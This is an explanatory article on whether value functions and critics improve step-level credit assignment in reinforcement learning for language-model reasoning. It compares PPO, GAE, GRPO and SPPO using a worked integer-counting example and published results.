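# Whether value-learning methods transfer reliably to step-level reasoning in language models

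## Reasoning treated as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Many of the best methods for board games, video games and simulated robots also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how promising the current situation is. With this estimate, the program can learn before the game ends. If a chess program's estimated chance of winning falls sharply after one move, that move was probably a mistake, whatever the final result.

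Large language models write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning was first applied to them at scale in 2022, with OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Developers have since used it to train models that reason by writing a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. An automatic check compares the final answer with the known one and gives a *verifiable reward*, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a response to a grade-school word problem at around 500 tokens, and reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

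Grading a 23,000-token answer only as right or wrong doesn't show which tokens mattered. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*, which is far older than language models. Value functions are the classical solution, and it is appealing to apply them to text by treating a partial answer like a position in a board game, estimating the chance that it leads to a correct answer, and tracking where that estimate rises and falls. Whether this works depends on several assumptions, and we need the formal framework to see them.

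### The parts of the process

Reinforcement learning theory describes its problems as *Markov decision processes*, which have states, actions available in each state, a transition rule that gives the next state, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Text also fits this scheme.

- The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, also called the prefix.
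- The action $a_t$ is the next piece of text. It can be a single token, a longer segment such as a sentence or line (a *step*), or even the whole response; Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, write down one process that covers all of these.
- The transition appends the action to the prefix. There is no dice roll and no opponent, so all the chance in the process comes from the model's own sampling.
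- The reward is zero until the response ends. Then the checker delivers $R$, either 1 or 0.
- The discount factor is normally 1, since every response ends sooner or later.

The language model is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Its adjustable parameters are $\theta$. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, or one continuation sampled from a given prefix.

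The rest of the argument uses an invented example in which a weak model is asked how many integers n satisfy n² < 20. The correct answer is 9 (the integers from −4 to 4), and the model reaches it half the time. In one rollout it writes three steps. The first correctly states that n must lie between −4 and 4. The second concludes that n can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, omitting zero and the negative numbers. The third gives the answer 4, and the checker returns 0.

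### Value, Q-value and advantage

The *return* from a point in the response is the total reward still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $T$ is the last step. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the return from every state in a response is the same number, $R$. The *value* of a state is the expected return if the current policy carries on from there. For a right-or-wrong reward that is just a probability of success:

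$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s] = \Pr{}_\pi(R = 1 \mid s)$$

The *Q-value* fixes the next action first and lets the policy continue afterwards, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s, a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

So the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Text brings a simplification here, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive in two lines. Because an action only extends the prefix, taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is the same thing as being in state $s_{t+1}$. The Q-value of a step is therefore the value of the prefix that follows it, and

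$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

At the last step, the actual reward $R$ replaces the next value. A step's advantage is the change it makes in the probability of success.

In the example, let that probability be 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 after the first step, 0.1 after the second and 0 after the third. The model still has a 10% chance after its mistake because it sometimes notices the missing numbers and goes back. The true advantages are then +0.4, −0.8 and −0.1. In any response, the true advantages add up to the final result minus the starting value, which here is −0.5.

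These quantities don't measure whether a sentence is true. A value describes how likely one particular policy is to succeed from a given point, so a model better at catching its own mistakes would have a higher value after the same bad second step. A correct step can have an advantage of zero if the model was going to succeed anyway. Most steps seem to have an advantage near zero. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability of success after each step on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In one response printed in full in the paper, a single step is decisive, and the model always finishes correctly from there on.

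### Two ways to learn a value

These probabilities can't be read directly from a model, so training has to estimate them, usually with a second network called the *critic*. The critic typically starts as a copy of the language model, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number for each prefix.

The first way to train the critic is to average outcomes. After each response, training pushes the critic's prediction at every prefix towards the final reward by minimising the squared error $(V_\phi(s_t) - R)^2$, where φ stands for the critic's parameters. The failed solution thus gives a target of 0 at all of its prefixes, including the one worth 0.9. The critic can still learn the value 0.9, because the mean of the targets minimises the squared error and nine in ten responses that pass through that prefix will give a target of 1. However, any single target gives very little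 information about its prefix.

A more direct version of averaging does without the critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues feed a prefix back to the model, sample $K$ fresh continuations and take their mean reward:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

This is a *Monte Carlo value*. It is correct on average for any $K$, but a precise estimate takes many samples. Even with 128 continuations, the standard error at a true value of 0.5 is about 0.04, which is larger than the effect of many individual steps.

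The other way is *bootstrapping*. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes methods that update estimates partly from other learned estimates, "without waiting for a final outcome". In its simplest form, the critic's target at a prefix is its own prediction one step later, $r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$. If the critic already predicts 0.1 after the blunder in the example's second step, the prefix before that step gets a target of 0.1 from this response, and something near 1 from another response that lists the integers properly. These targets reflect what came next, whereas aверdict on the final answer alone combines the effects of everything that came later. The weakness is that a wrong prediction late in the response produces a wrong target earlier on. Yang and colleagues find that most training of language models relies on Monte Carlo outcomes and that bootstrapping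 is comparatively little explored. They leave open whether more of it would help.

### Turning values into updates

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the model's parameters in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\right]$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. Actions with positive estimates become more probable and actions with negative ones less so. The methods below differ mainly in how they fill in $\hat A_t$, and for that reason "credit" will mean this number.

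**PPO.** Proximal Policy Optimization comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who wanted to take several update steps on the same batch of samples. Doing that naively tends to wreck the policy. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the one that produced the sample, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)\right]$$

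With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of an action with positive credit above 120% of its old value, or to lower the probability of an action with negative credit below 80% of its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

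**GAE.** PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic by Generalized Advantage Estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed on simulated walking robots. It starts from the critic's one-step surprise, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$, with the value after the end set to zero, and adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

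$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the current surprise counts, so the credit is the critic's estimate of how much the step changed the value. At λ = 1, with γ also at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the outcome minus the prediction. That estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is, but it is noisy. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but introduce bias wherever the critic is wrong.

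**GRPO.** Group Relative Policy Optimization, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses (64 in the original experiments), and every token of response $i$ gets the same credit:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for the change. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only at the last token may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. With the new method, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Under the formula, when all responses in a group are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

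### What each method does with the failed solution

If half the group answered the integer question correctly, the mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token of the failed solution gets an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The other rows of the table use the GAE formula with each step as one action.

| Credit for | Step 1 (sound) | Step 2 (blunder) | Step 3 (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
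| True advantage | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| GRPO, half the group correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| PPO, λ = 1, perfect critic | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| PPO, λ = 1, critic stuck at 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95, perfect critic | −0.45 | −0.90 | −0.1 |
| PPO, λ = 0, perfect critic | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| PPO, λ = 0, critic stuck at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A critic that outputs 0.5 everywhere turns PPO at λ = 1 into GRPO with a different scale. Its output reflects the problem's difficulty but doesn't distinguish between steps of the solution. The same critic does worse at λ = 0, where the mistaken step gets no penalty and the last line, which only states the result of that mistake, gets all of it. A perfect critic at λ = 0 recovers the true advantages exactly, so the critic's accuracy matters most at this setting.

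The sound first step gets −0.5 even with a perfect critic because, at λ = 1, its credit is the outcome of this one response minus the critic's value for the prompt. That value is correctly 0.5, but the response fails because of a later blunder. Nine in ten continuations from the prefix after step 1 succeed and give the step a credit of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, while one in ten fails and gives −0.5. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4, which is the true advantage. Likewise, the credit for step 2 is +0.1 in the one case in ten where the model recovers and −0.9 otherwise, for an average of −0.8.

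GRPO also gets the direction right on average. With the group's success rate held at one half, step 1 receives +1 nine times in ten and −1 once, for an average of +0.8, which is the true +0.4 divided by the standard deviation of 0.5. The blunder averages −0.8, while an average second step written from the same prefix receives +0.8. The blunder therefore scores 1.6 below the average second step, which is again the true −0.8 divided by 0.5. Measuring from the prompt's success rate shifts the scores of all second steps from that prefix by the same amount, which does not change the expected gradient. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. The probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and a constant that depends only on the state adds nothing to the expected gradient.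 The paper also proves that one reward for the whole response is enough for an unbiased estimate of the token-level gradient, provided that reward equals the (discounted) sum of the true rewards of the individual tokens.

That result holds on average, but individual outcomes are noisy. When half of responses succeed, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. Measuring a step worth 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02 therefore takes (0.5/0.02)² = 625 responses through the same prefix. Outside toy examples, a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so in practice the averaging has to happen in the network's parameters, across similar steps in different responses. An estimate that could score the step directly from a single response would make those extra samples unnecessary. The case for learning values is therefore that it could reduce noise and improve efficiency, since the final reward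 already gives the right direction on average.

### Four assumptions

For value learning to deliver that saving on reasoning text, four things have to hold.

The first is that text makes a suitable decision process. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual formulation does not. If states are only strings of past actions, and the final reward is spread evenly over all tokens, then writing a response amounts to making a single choice from a very large set and receiving a reward for it. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, and it involves no sequence of decisions. Consistent with this argument, the paper found that repeated supervised training on the model's own responses, sorted into right and wrong by the checker, performed comparably to GRPO on grade-school word problems and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The objection is strong against GRPO,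 which does spread credit evenly, but weaker against the decision process itself, where 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 remain different values whether or not an algorithm uses them. It does not settle whether tokens or lines of text are sensible units for a decision.

The second assumption is that a critic can learn values from final verdicts alone. This is difficult because every prefix in a response shares one target, most prefixes appear only once, and the policy whose success the critic predicts changes with every update. Standard PPO has failed on long responses. Shan and colleagues suspect a deeper obstacle, which is that judging a half-finished argument may take more sequential computation than a critic performs in a single pass.

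Thirdly, the learned values must separate good steps from bad. This asks for more than a low average error, since a critic can predict quite well which problems the model will solve and still be flat along each response, like the one stuck at 0.5. Wang and colleagues show a real case. A model working on a trigonometric equation went from a correct line to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution, and Monte Carlo sampling put the change in its chance of success at −0.992. The PPO critic put it at +0.036. (Some systems sidestep the critic here with a *process reward model*, which scores each reasoning step and can serve as an extra reward.)

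The last assumption is that better values produce a better policy. The theorem of He and colleagues shows why this can't be taken for granted. At λ = 1, even a useless critic leaves the expected gradient correct, so a good one can only make the same updates less noisy. A developer can also reduce noise by using the critic's share of memory and computing time to sample more responses. At lower λ, a good critic can contribute more, but a bad one can do real damage, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

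## How text differs from games and control, and what counts as a step

Value methods became known for their success on Atari video games, simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics program, and board games such as Go. The table compares reasoning text with all three on the properties these methods rely on.

| Property | Atari | MuJoCo | Go | Reasoning text | Effect in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
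| What follows an action | Unknown to the learner at first | Unknown to the learner at first | Known rules, then an opponent's reply | The prefix grows by the chosen words | Helps |
| Restarting from any state | Possible with saved games | Possible in simulation | Possible | Possible | Helps |
| Reward | During play | At every time step | At the end | At the end | Hurts |
| Different paths reaching one state | Common | Approximate, since similar postures recur | Common | Never | Hurts |
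| Choices per decision | Up to 18 | A few continuous joint forces | Up to 362 | About 128,000 tokens | Hurts less than the number suggests |
| Starting policy | Usually random | Usually random | Random in AlphaZero | Already competent | Helps, but weakens the case for a critic |

### Known transitions and free restarts

A program learning an Atari game has to find out what each button does. A language model has nothing of the kind to find out, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this as a reason why simpler learning methods can work on text. (Tools complicate matters. If the model runs code or searches the web, the result also enters the prefix, and the model can't fully predict it.)

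Restarting is just as easy, whereas a physical robot can't return to the instant before it fell. Monte Carlo value estimates depend on restarting. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, which restarts from the prompt. The model answers again, always choosing the most likely token, and that answer's reward becomes the baseline. VinePPO restarts from the middle of a response instead.

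Both properties make values easier to measure, but they also reduce the need for a critic, because a trainer can estimate values directly by sampling rather than with a network that predicts them. This holds at least until responses become so long that the extra sampling takes too much compute.

### Histories that never meet

In most Atari and MuJoCo tasks, real rewards arrive throughout an episode and correct the critic's predictions. In text, the only reward comes at the end, when the final answer is judged. The lack of earlier rewards can't be the whole difficulty, though, because Go also has only a final result, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned excellent position values by playing against itself.

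In Go, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the result of one game is evidence about other games that reach that position. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) quantifies this benefit. In its example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page, and visitors who click all arrive at the same checkout. Averaging outcomes estimates each version's value separately from its own few sales, while bootstrapping estimates the checkout's value once, from everyone who got there, and multiplies it by each version's click rate.

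Their theorem measures the benefit with a coefficient C(s). For each later state, take the share of all visits to it that came by way of s, then average those shares, giving more weight to the later states that contribute most to the noise. As the number of trajectories grows,

$$\frac{\text{squared error of bootstrapping at } s}{\text{squared error of averaging at } s} \;\to\; C(s)$$

In a simulated process with about 120 stages and five states per stage, bootstrapping cut the squared error of value estimates roughly fivefold. It cut the squared error by up to a factor of 100 for estimates of the difference between two states' values, which is what an advantage measures.

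Prefixes get none of this benefit, because every response that reaches a given 300-token prefix has passed through that prefix's first 200 tokens. Each share is therefore 1, so C(s) = 1 and bootstrapping has exactly the same error as averaging. Cheikhi and Russo likewise note that the benefit disappears in the shop example if the state records which page the visitor came from.

The theorem assumes a separate table entry for every state, and a neural critic could do better by treating two wordings of the same algebra as nearly the same state. How much a network pools such states is an open question, and its usefulness as a critic for text depends heavily on the answer. The network also has to separate prefixes that look almost identical. A wrong minus sign at token 5,001 may cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, even though the first 5,000 tokens are unchanged. A robot's neighbouring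 states also look alike, but they usually have similar values.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, tested how a learner performs when given a history instead of a compact state. They started with a toy lock that opens after ten correct binary choices and resets after a wrong one. A small network given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. The same kind of network, given the list of its past actions instead, had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps.

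They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on Sudoku, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the number puzzle Futoshiki. The scores are the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over 128 attempts per puzzle.

| What the model sees before each move | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and all moves so far | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and all moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
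| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

Most of the gain on the two harder puzzles comes from giving the model the current board, and removing the history improves results further. Yuan and Xie attribute this to how many cases a learner must cover. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of moves, and a learner that conditions on histories may have to cover them all. The number of distinct boards can be far smaller.

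These numbers may not apply directly to mathematical reasoning, for two reasons. First, the experiment had no critic, so it shows that histories make policies hard to learn but only suggests the same for values. Second, it prevented the model from reasoning before each move, because models allowed to do so tended to write out the coming boards themselves, so ordinary chain-of-thought text may contain a rough version of the missing board. Yuan and Xie suggest using the set of results established so far as the state in a proof, but they don't test this.

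### Many tokens, few likely ones

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Yang and colleagues. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that an action space of this size greatly enlarges the search. But Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that a pretrained model given a prompt puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens at each position. Vocabulary size also makes no difference to a state-value critic, since it outputs one number per prefix. It matters more for methods that score every possible action.

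The competent starting policy has a larger effect. It produces some correct answers from the start of training, without which it would learn nothing from a reward that comes only at the end. It may also remove some of the noise that critics are meant to reduce. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this in training from human preferences, where a learned reward model scores each complete response. They found that lowering λ in PPO from 1, which makes training rely more on the critic's later predictions, steadily reduced the reward. PPO's clipping affected fewer than 5% of cases per batch, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

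Those results come from short texts. On the dialogue dataset for which the paper reports lengths, no method averaged more than about 105 tokens per response. The results are good evidence that training is more stable with a pretrained language policy than with a randomly initialised robot policy, but weak evidence about training on 23,000-token solutions.

### Token, step or whole response

An action can be a token, a whole response or something in between, and *CPGD* (2025) describes the first two as the usual choices. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V to the power n possible actions of n tokens. For V = 128,000 and a response of 500 tokens, this gives:

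| Action | Possible actions | Decisions per response | What the credit measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 128,000 | 500 | Change in the chance of success at one token |
| Line of 20 tokens | About 10¹⁰² | 25 | Change across the line |
| Whole response | About 10²⁵⁵⁴ | 1 | Result minus the prompt's value |

The huge numbers of alternatives matter less than they seem to, because the model writes one token at a time whatever the unit and never has to list them. The choice of unit also doesn't change the true values. *ArCHer* (2024) shows this for dialogue, where a policy has the same value in a process built from utterances as in an equivalent one built from tokens. The unit determines how many values need estimating and how precisely credit assignment can locate a mistake.

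A coarse unit can hide the difference between good and bad steps. In the integer problem, the three steps took the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1, then to 0. If the first two steps form one segment, that segment's advantage is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The total is right, but training now discourages the sound first step along with the mistaken second one. With finer units, an estimator has to identify the few tokens that matter from hundreds or thousands of noisy differences in estimated value. The number of decisions also isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on when the model stops.

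The simplest way to divide text into steps is at line breaks, as VinePPO does. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider two other rules in *Segment Policy Optimization*. The first cuts after a fixed number of tokens, which is easy but can produce short segments over which the value doesn't change. The second cuts after a set number of low-probability tokens, on the theory that values tend to change where the model was unsure. Neither rule requires a segment to be a complete thought, so a "step" in this literature is often just a convenient unit of text and need not be a logical step.

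Guo and colleagues' method, which uses segments and Monte Carlo values, scored 6 to 12 percentage points higher than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method differs from both in its estimator as well as its unit, so the comparison doesn't show how much the unit contributed.

### The case for a single choice

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that when nothing happens between the prompt and the reward except the model's own writing, modeling partial responses is unnecessary, and the problem is better treated as a contextual bandit with the whole response as a single action. They compared a token-level method, which used a learned baseline for every prefix and λ = 1, with a whole-response method whose baseline was a running average of past rewards. A language model judged each method's outputs against reference responses. On summaries, the whole-response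 method won 70.7% of comparisons and the token-level method won 70.4%. On dialogue, the rates were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with another. PPO did worse in all three settings, at 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, carried the argument over to mathematical reasoning. They believe GRPO works because it already treats a response as one choice, and that its real weakness is the cost of sampling a whole group for each prompt. Their algorithm, Sequence-Level PPO, keeps a critic but asks it for only one number per prompt, the probability that the model will solve the problem. After a single response, every token gets the same credit:

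$$\hat A = R - V_\phi(\text{prompt})$$

This is the critic "stuck at 0.5" from the earlier table, built on purpose.

Wang and colleagues trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
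| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO, 1 response per prompt | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.56 |

SPPO scored only about one point higher than GRPO, but it matched GRPO's best score with a 5.9-fold speed-up. The critic that made this speed-up possible was fairly crude. On 200 prompts, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with measured success rates, and it predicted about 0.5 for problems that the model almost never solved. Each failure on such a problem therefore gets a credit of −0.5, whereas a group average would give 0.

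The reason token-level PPO did worse is less clear. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the long chain of predictions between the verdict and the early tokens, which they say introduces bias. But they ran PPO with λ = 1, where a bad critic adds noise but no bias, apart from the effects of clipping. They also object that credit vanishes near the end of a correct response, once the critic already predicts success. This would happen even with a perfect critic, because the remaining tokens barely affect the outcome. In a control experiment, giving token-level PPO the same loss function as SPPO didn't fix the problem, and by step 500 scores had fallen so far that they stopped both PPO runs. So the token-level critic was doing harm in this setup, but the experiment doesn't show why.

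Individual steps can matter even in a problem that reduces to a bandit. Any deterministic puzzle with a reward only at the end, including Sokoban, reduces to one choice among complete move sequences, yet some single moves in Sokoban make the puzzle unsolvable. The reduction is mathematically sound, but it discards the information about where things went wrong. Samineni and colleagues argue that current training amounts to a bandit, but they also cite work on "thought anchors" which found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the final answer. They also note that GRPO as originally written divides each response's credit equally among its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token wrong answer. They think this drives much of the growth in response length that others have taken for deeper reasoning.

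An experiment by Yuan and Xie gives some idea of how much step-level credit could help. They replaced GRPO's uniform credit with the exact advantage of each move under best play, which an ordinary program can compute for these puzzles. With the move history still as its state, the four-billion-parameter model solved 54.8% of Futoshiki puzzles, up from 0.1%. It gained nothing on Sudoku, and a smaller model got worse at Futoshiki, from 61.3% to 44.1%. These runs skipped the supervised warm-up that the others had, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the larger model's gain on Futoshiki suggests that the middle of a response can matter.

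*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) also prefers the token-level view, but mainly because it provides a reward for each token. A final verdict doesn't provide these rewards, so anyone who adopts the token-level view for reasoning still needs another source for the intermediate values.

### Taking the critic away from robots

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether critics are generally dispensable by removing them in five classical environments, the kind where critics were developed: CartPole (balancing a pole), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), MountainCarContinuous (rocking a car out of a valley), and the simulated runners HalfCheetah and Humanoid. It compared standard PPO with versions that removed the critic or replaced it with random numbers, a moving average, the batch mean, or GRPO's mean and standard deviation. Each configuration had ten random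 seeds and a million environment steps.

PPO with its critic clearly outperformed the critic-free versions everywhere except CartPole. The critic-free versions mostly performed alike, so GRPO's normalisation added little over a plain average. None of them learned in HalfCheetah without discounting. HalfCheetah is the only one of the five environments where episodes never end early, and de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that early endings let a whole-episode score separate good behaviour from bad. The CartPole exception may mean little, because PPO often reached the maximum score there before its performance collapsed, and the team did not tune it extensively.

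The comparison wasn't quite even, because PPO updated after every 128 steps while the critic-free versions waited for complete episodes. In HalfCheetah, with eight copies running for 1,000 steps each, PPO got roughly 980 rounds of updates and the others got 125. Part of PPO's lead may therefore come from learning more often, although it needs a critic to learn before an episode ends. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because its groups mixed episodes with different starting states. Groups of eight generally beat larger ones, even though averaging over more episodes would be expected to help, so the episodes may not have been comparable. For text, every response in a group answers the same prompt.

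Wang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on control tasks after making them resemble language-model training. They first trained each policy to imitate successful runs, then gave it a single right-or-wrong reward at the end of each episode, with no discounting. Under these conditions, SPPO's one value per episode matched or beat PPO's value per state in all five environments, and PPO barely learned on a mountain-car task and a one-legged hopping robot. The two studies differ in too many details for a strict comparison, but neither involves any text. The ranking seems to depend on the reward and the starting policy, and it can reverse even when the states are compact and physical.

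Critics therefore seem to have disappeared from language-model training for practical reasons. Sampling the same prompt several times gives a usable baseline without a second large network, because a pretrained policy succeeds often enough for that baseline to work. A critic is also unusually hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of a response and responses never return to a shared state after they diverge. The states within a response can still differ in value, and doing without a critic becomes less attractive as responses get longer, because each extra sample takes more compute and its single reward covers more steps.

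## Learning targets over long responses, and why PPO collapsed

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, March 2025) reports the best-documented failure of a critic on reasoning text. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on a few dozen examples of reasoning at length before answering (chain of thought, or "CoT"). They then trained it with PPO on past AIME problems and some constructed ones, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy on the test problems fell from the start of training, and the responses got much shorter. After a later PPO run by the same group, the model answered without any reasoning.

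Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's collapse to two settings carried over from other work. The first, λ = 0.95, comes from Atari and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and add up to a noisy total. The second, starting the critic from a reward model, comes from training on human preferences. It looks natural because both networks take text as input and output one number.

Yuan and colleagues could rule out some simpler explanations. The checker reads only the final answer, so it does not favour short responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another possible cause. PPO usually applies a small penalty at every token for drifting from the starting model, so a longer response accumulates more of these penalties. But Yuan and colleagues had set that penalty to zero, which left the advantages as the remaining possible cause.

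### A critic that underrates beginnings

A reward model is trained to score complete responses, using only its output at the last token. Training doesn't directly target its outputs at earlier tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that these were lower the earlier the prefix. That is reasonable for a reward model, since an incomplete answer is a bad one, but it is an error for a critic. The true value of a prefix already accounts for the rest of the response, so its average over many responses stays the same from the first token to the last.

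A critic that starts from those weights predicts values that rise over the response. The change in value at each token, $V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$, is therefore positive whatever the token is. GAE adds up these changes to estimate advantages, and when Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against token position, the earliest tokens had the largest positive bias.

They go from there to shorter responses without explaining the link, but the formula suggests one. The token that ends a response gets a credit of $R - V_\phi(s_T)$. Suppose the critic predicts −0.8 after 50 tokens and −0.2 after 5,000. A wrong answer ($R = -1$) then gets −0.2 after 50 tokens and −0.8 after 5,000, while a right answer ($R = 1$) gets +1.8 and +1.2, so stopping early earns more credit whether the answer is right or wrong.

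There is also a length effect that pulls the other way. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that with λ below 1 the average credit per token in a response of length T is roughly

$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} \quad \text{plus an error of up to about} \quad \frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

where ε is the largest change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. (Strictly, R here is the reward minus the critic's last prediction.) A penalty hurts less per token when more tokens share it, so failure should make responses longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, and the training loss did fall as the responses grew.

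The ByteDance model presumably also failed most of its problems early on, yet it produced shorter responses. The error term can explain this, because in a 1,000-token response, critic predictions that rise by only 0.001 per token contribute as much to the average credit as a reward of 1.

### A reward that fades on the way back

The other inherited setting, λ = 0.95, affects what the critic learns from. In standard PPO the critic's target is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. For a token that comes $k$ tokens before the last one, with γ = 1, this works out as

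$$\hat V_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda^{l-1} V_\phi(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{k} R$$

The weights sum to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual result. The result's weight is $\lambda^k$ at a distance of $k$ tokens. With λ = 0.95, this is about 0.006 at 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. Nearly all the remaining weight falls on predictions for the next few dozen tokens, so near the start of a long response, the critic is trained almost entirely to match its own predictions.

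This problem is less severe in robotics, where rewards are frequent. In text, information about the result can still reach earlier prefixes over repeated updates, because each prefix learns from slightly later ones. But if each prefix had its own table entry and each update carried that information back about 20 tokens, a 10,000-token response would need roughly 500 updates, and the policy changes at every one. A network that generalises across prefixes could need fewer, though a critic that starts with the wrong slope needs a lot of correction.

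### Why bootstrapped targets are less stable

At λ = 1 the sum disappears and the target is just R. Training the critic is then ordinary regression, in which the target for a given response stays fixed and each update reduces a well-defined error.

When λ is below 1, the targets change whenever the critic does. Temporal-difference training handles this by treating the target as a constant during each update, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, gives the same instruction for GAE. The update therefore follows only part of the gradient and doesn't steadily reduce any single error. If the critic overrates late prefixes, it also raises the targets for earlier ones. Because all prefixes share the same parameters, learning those targets can push the late predictions even higher.

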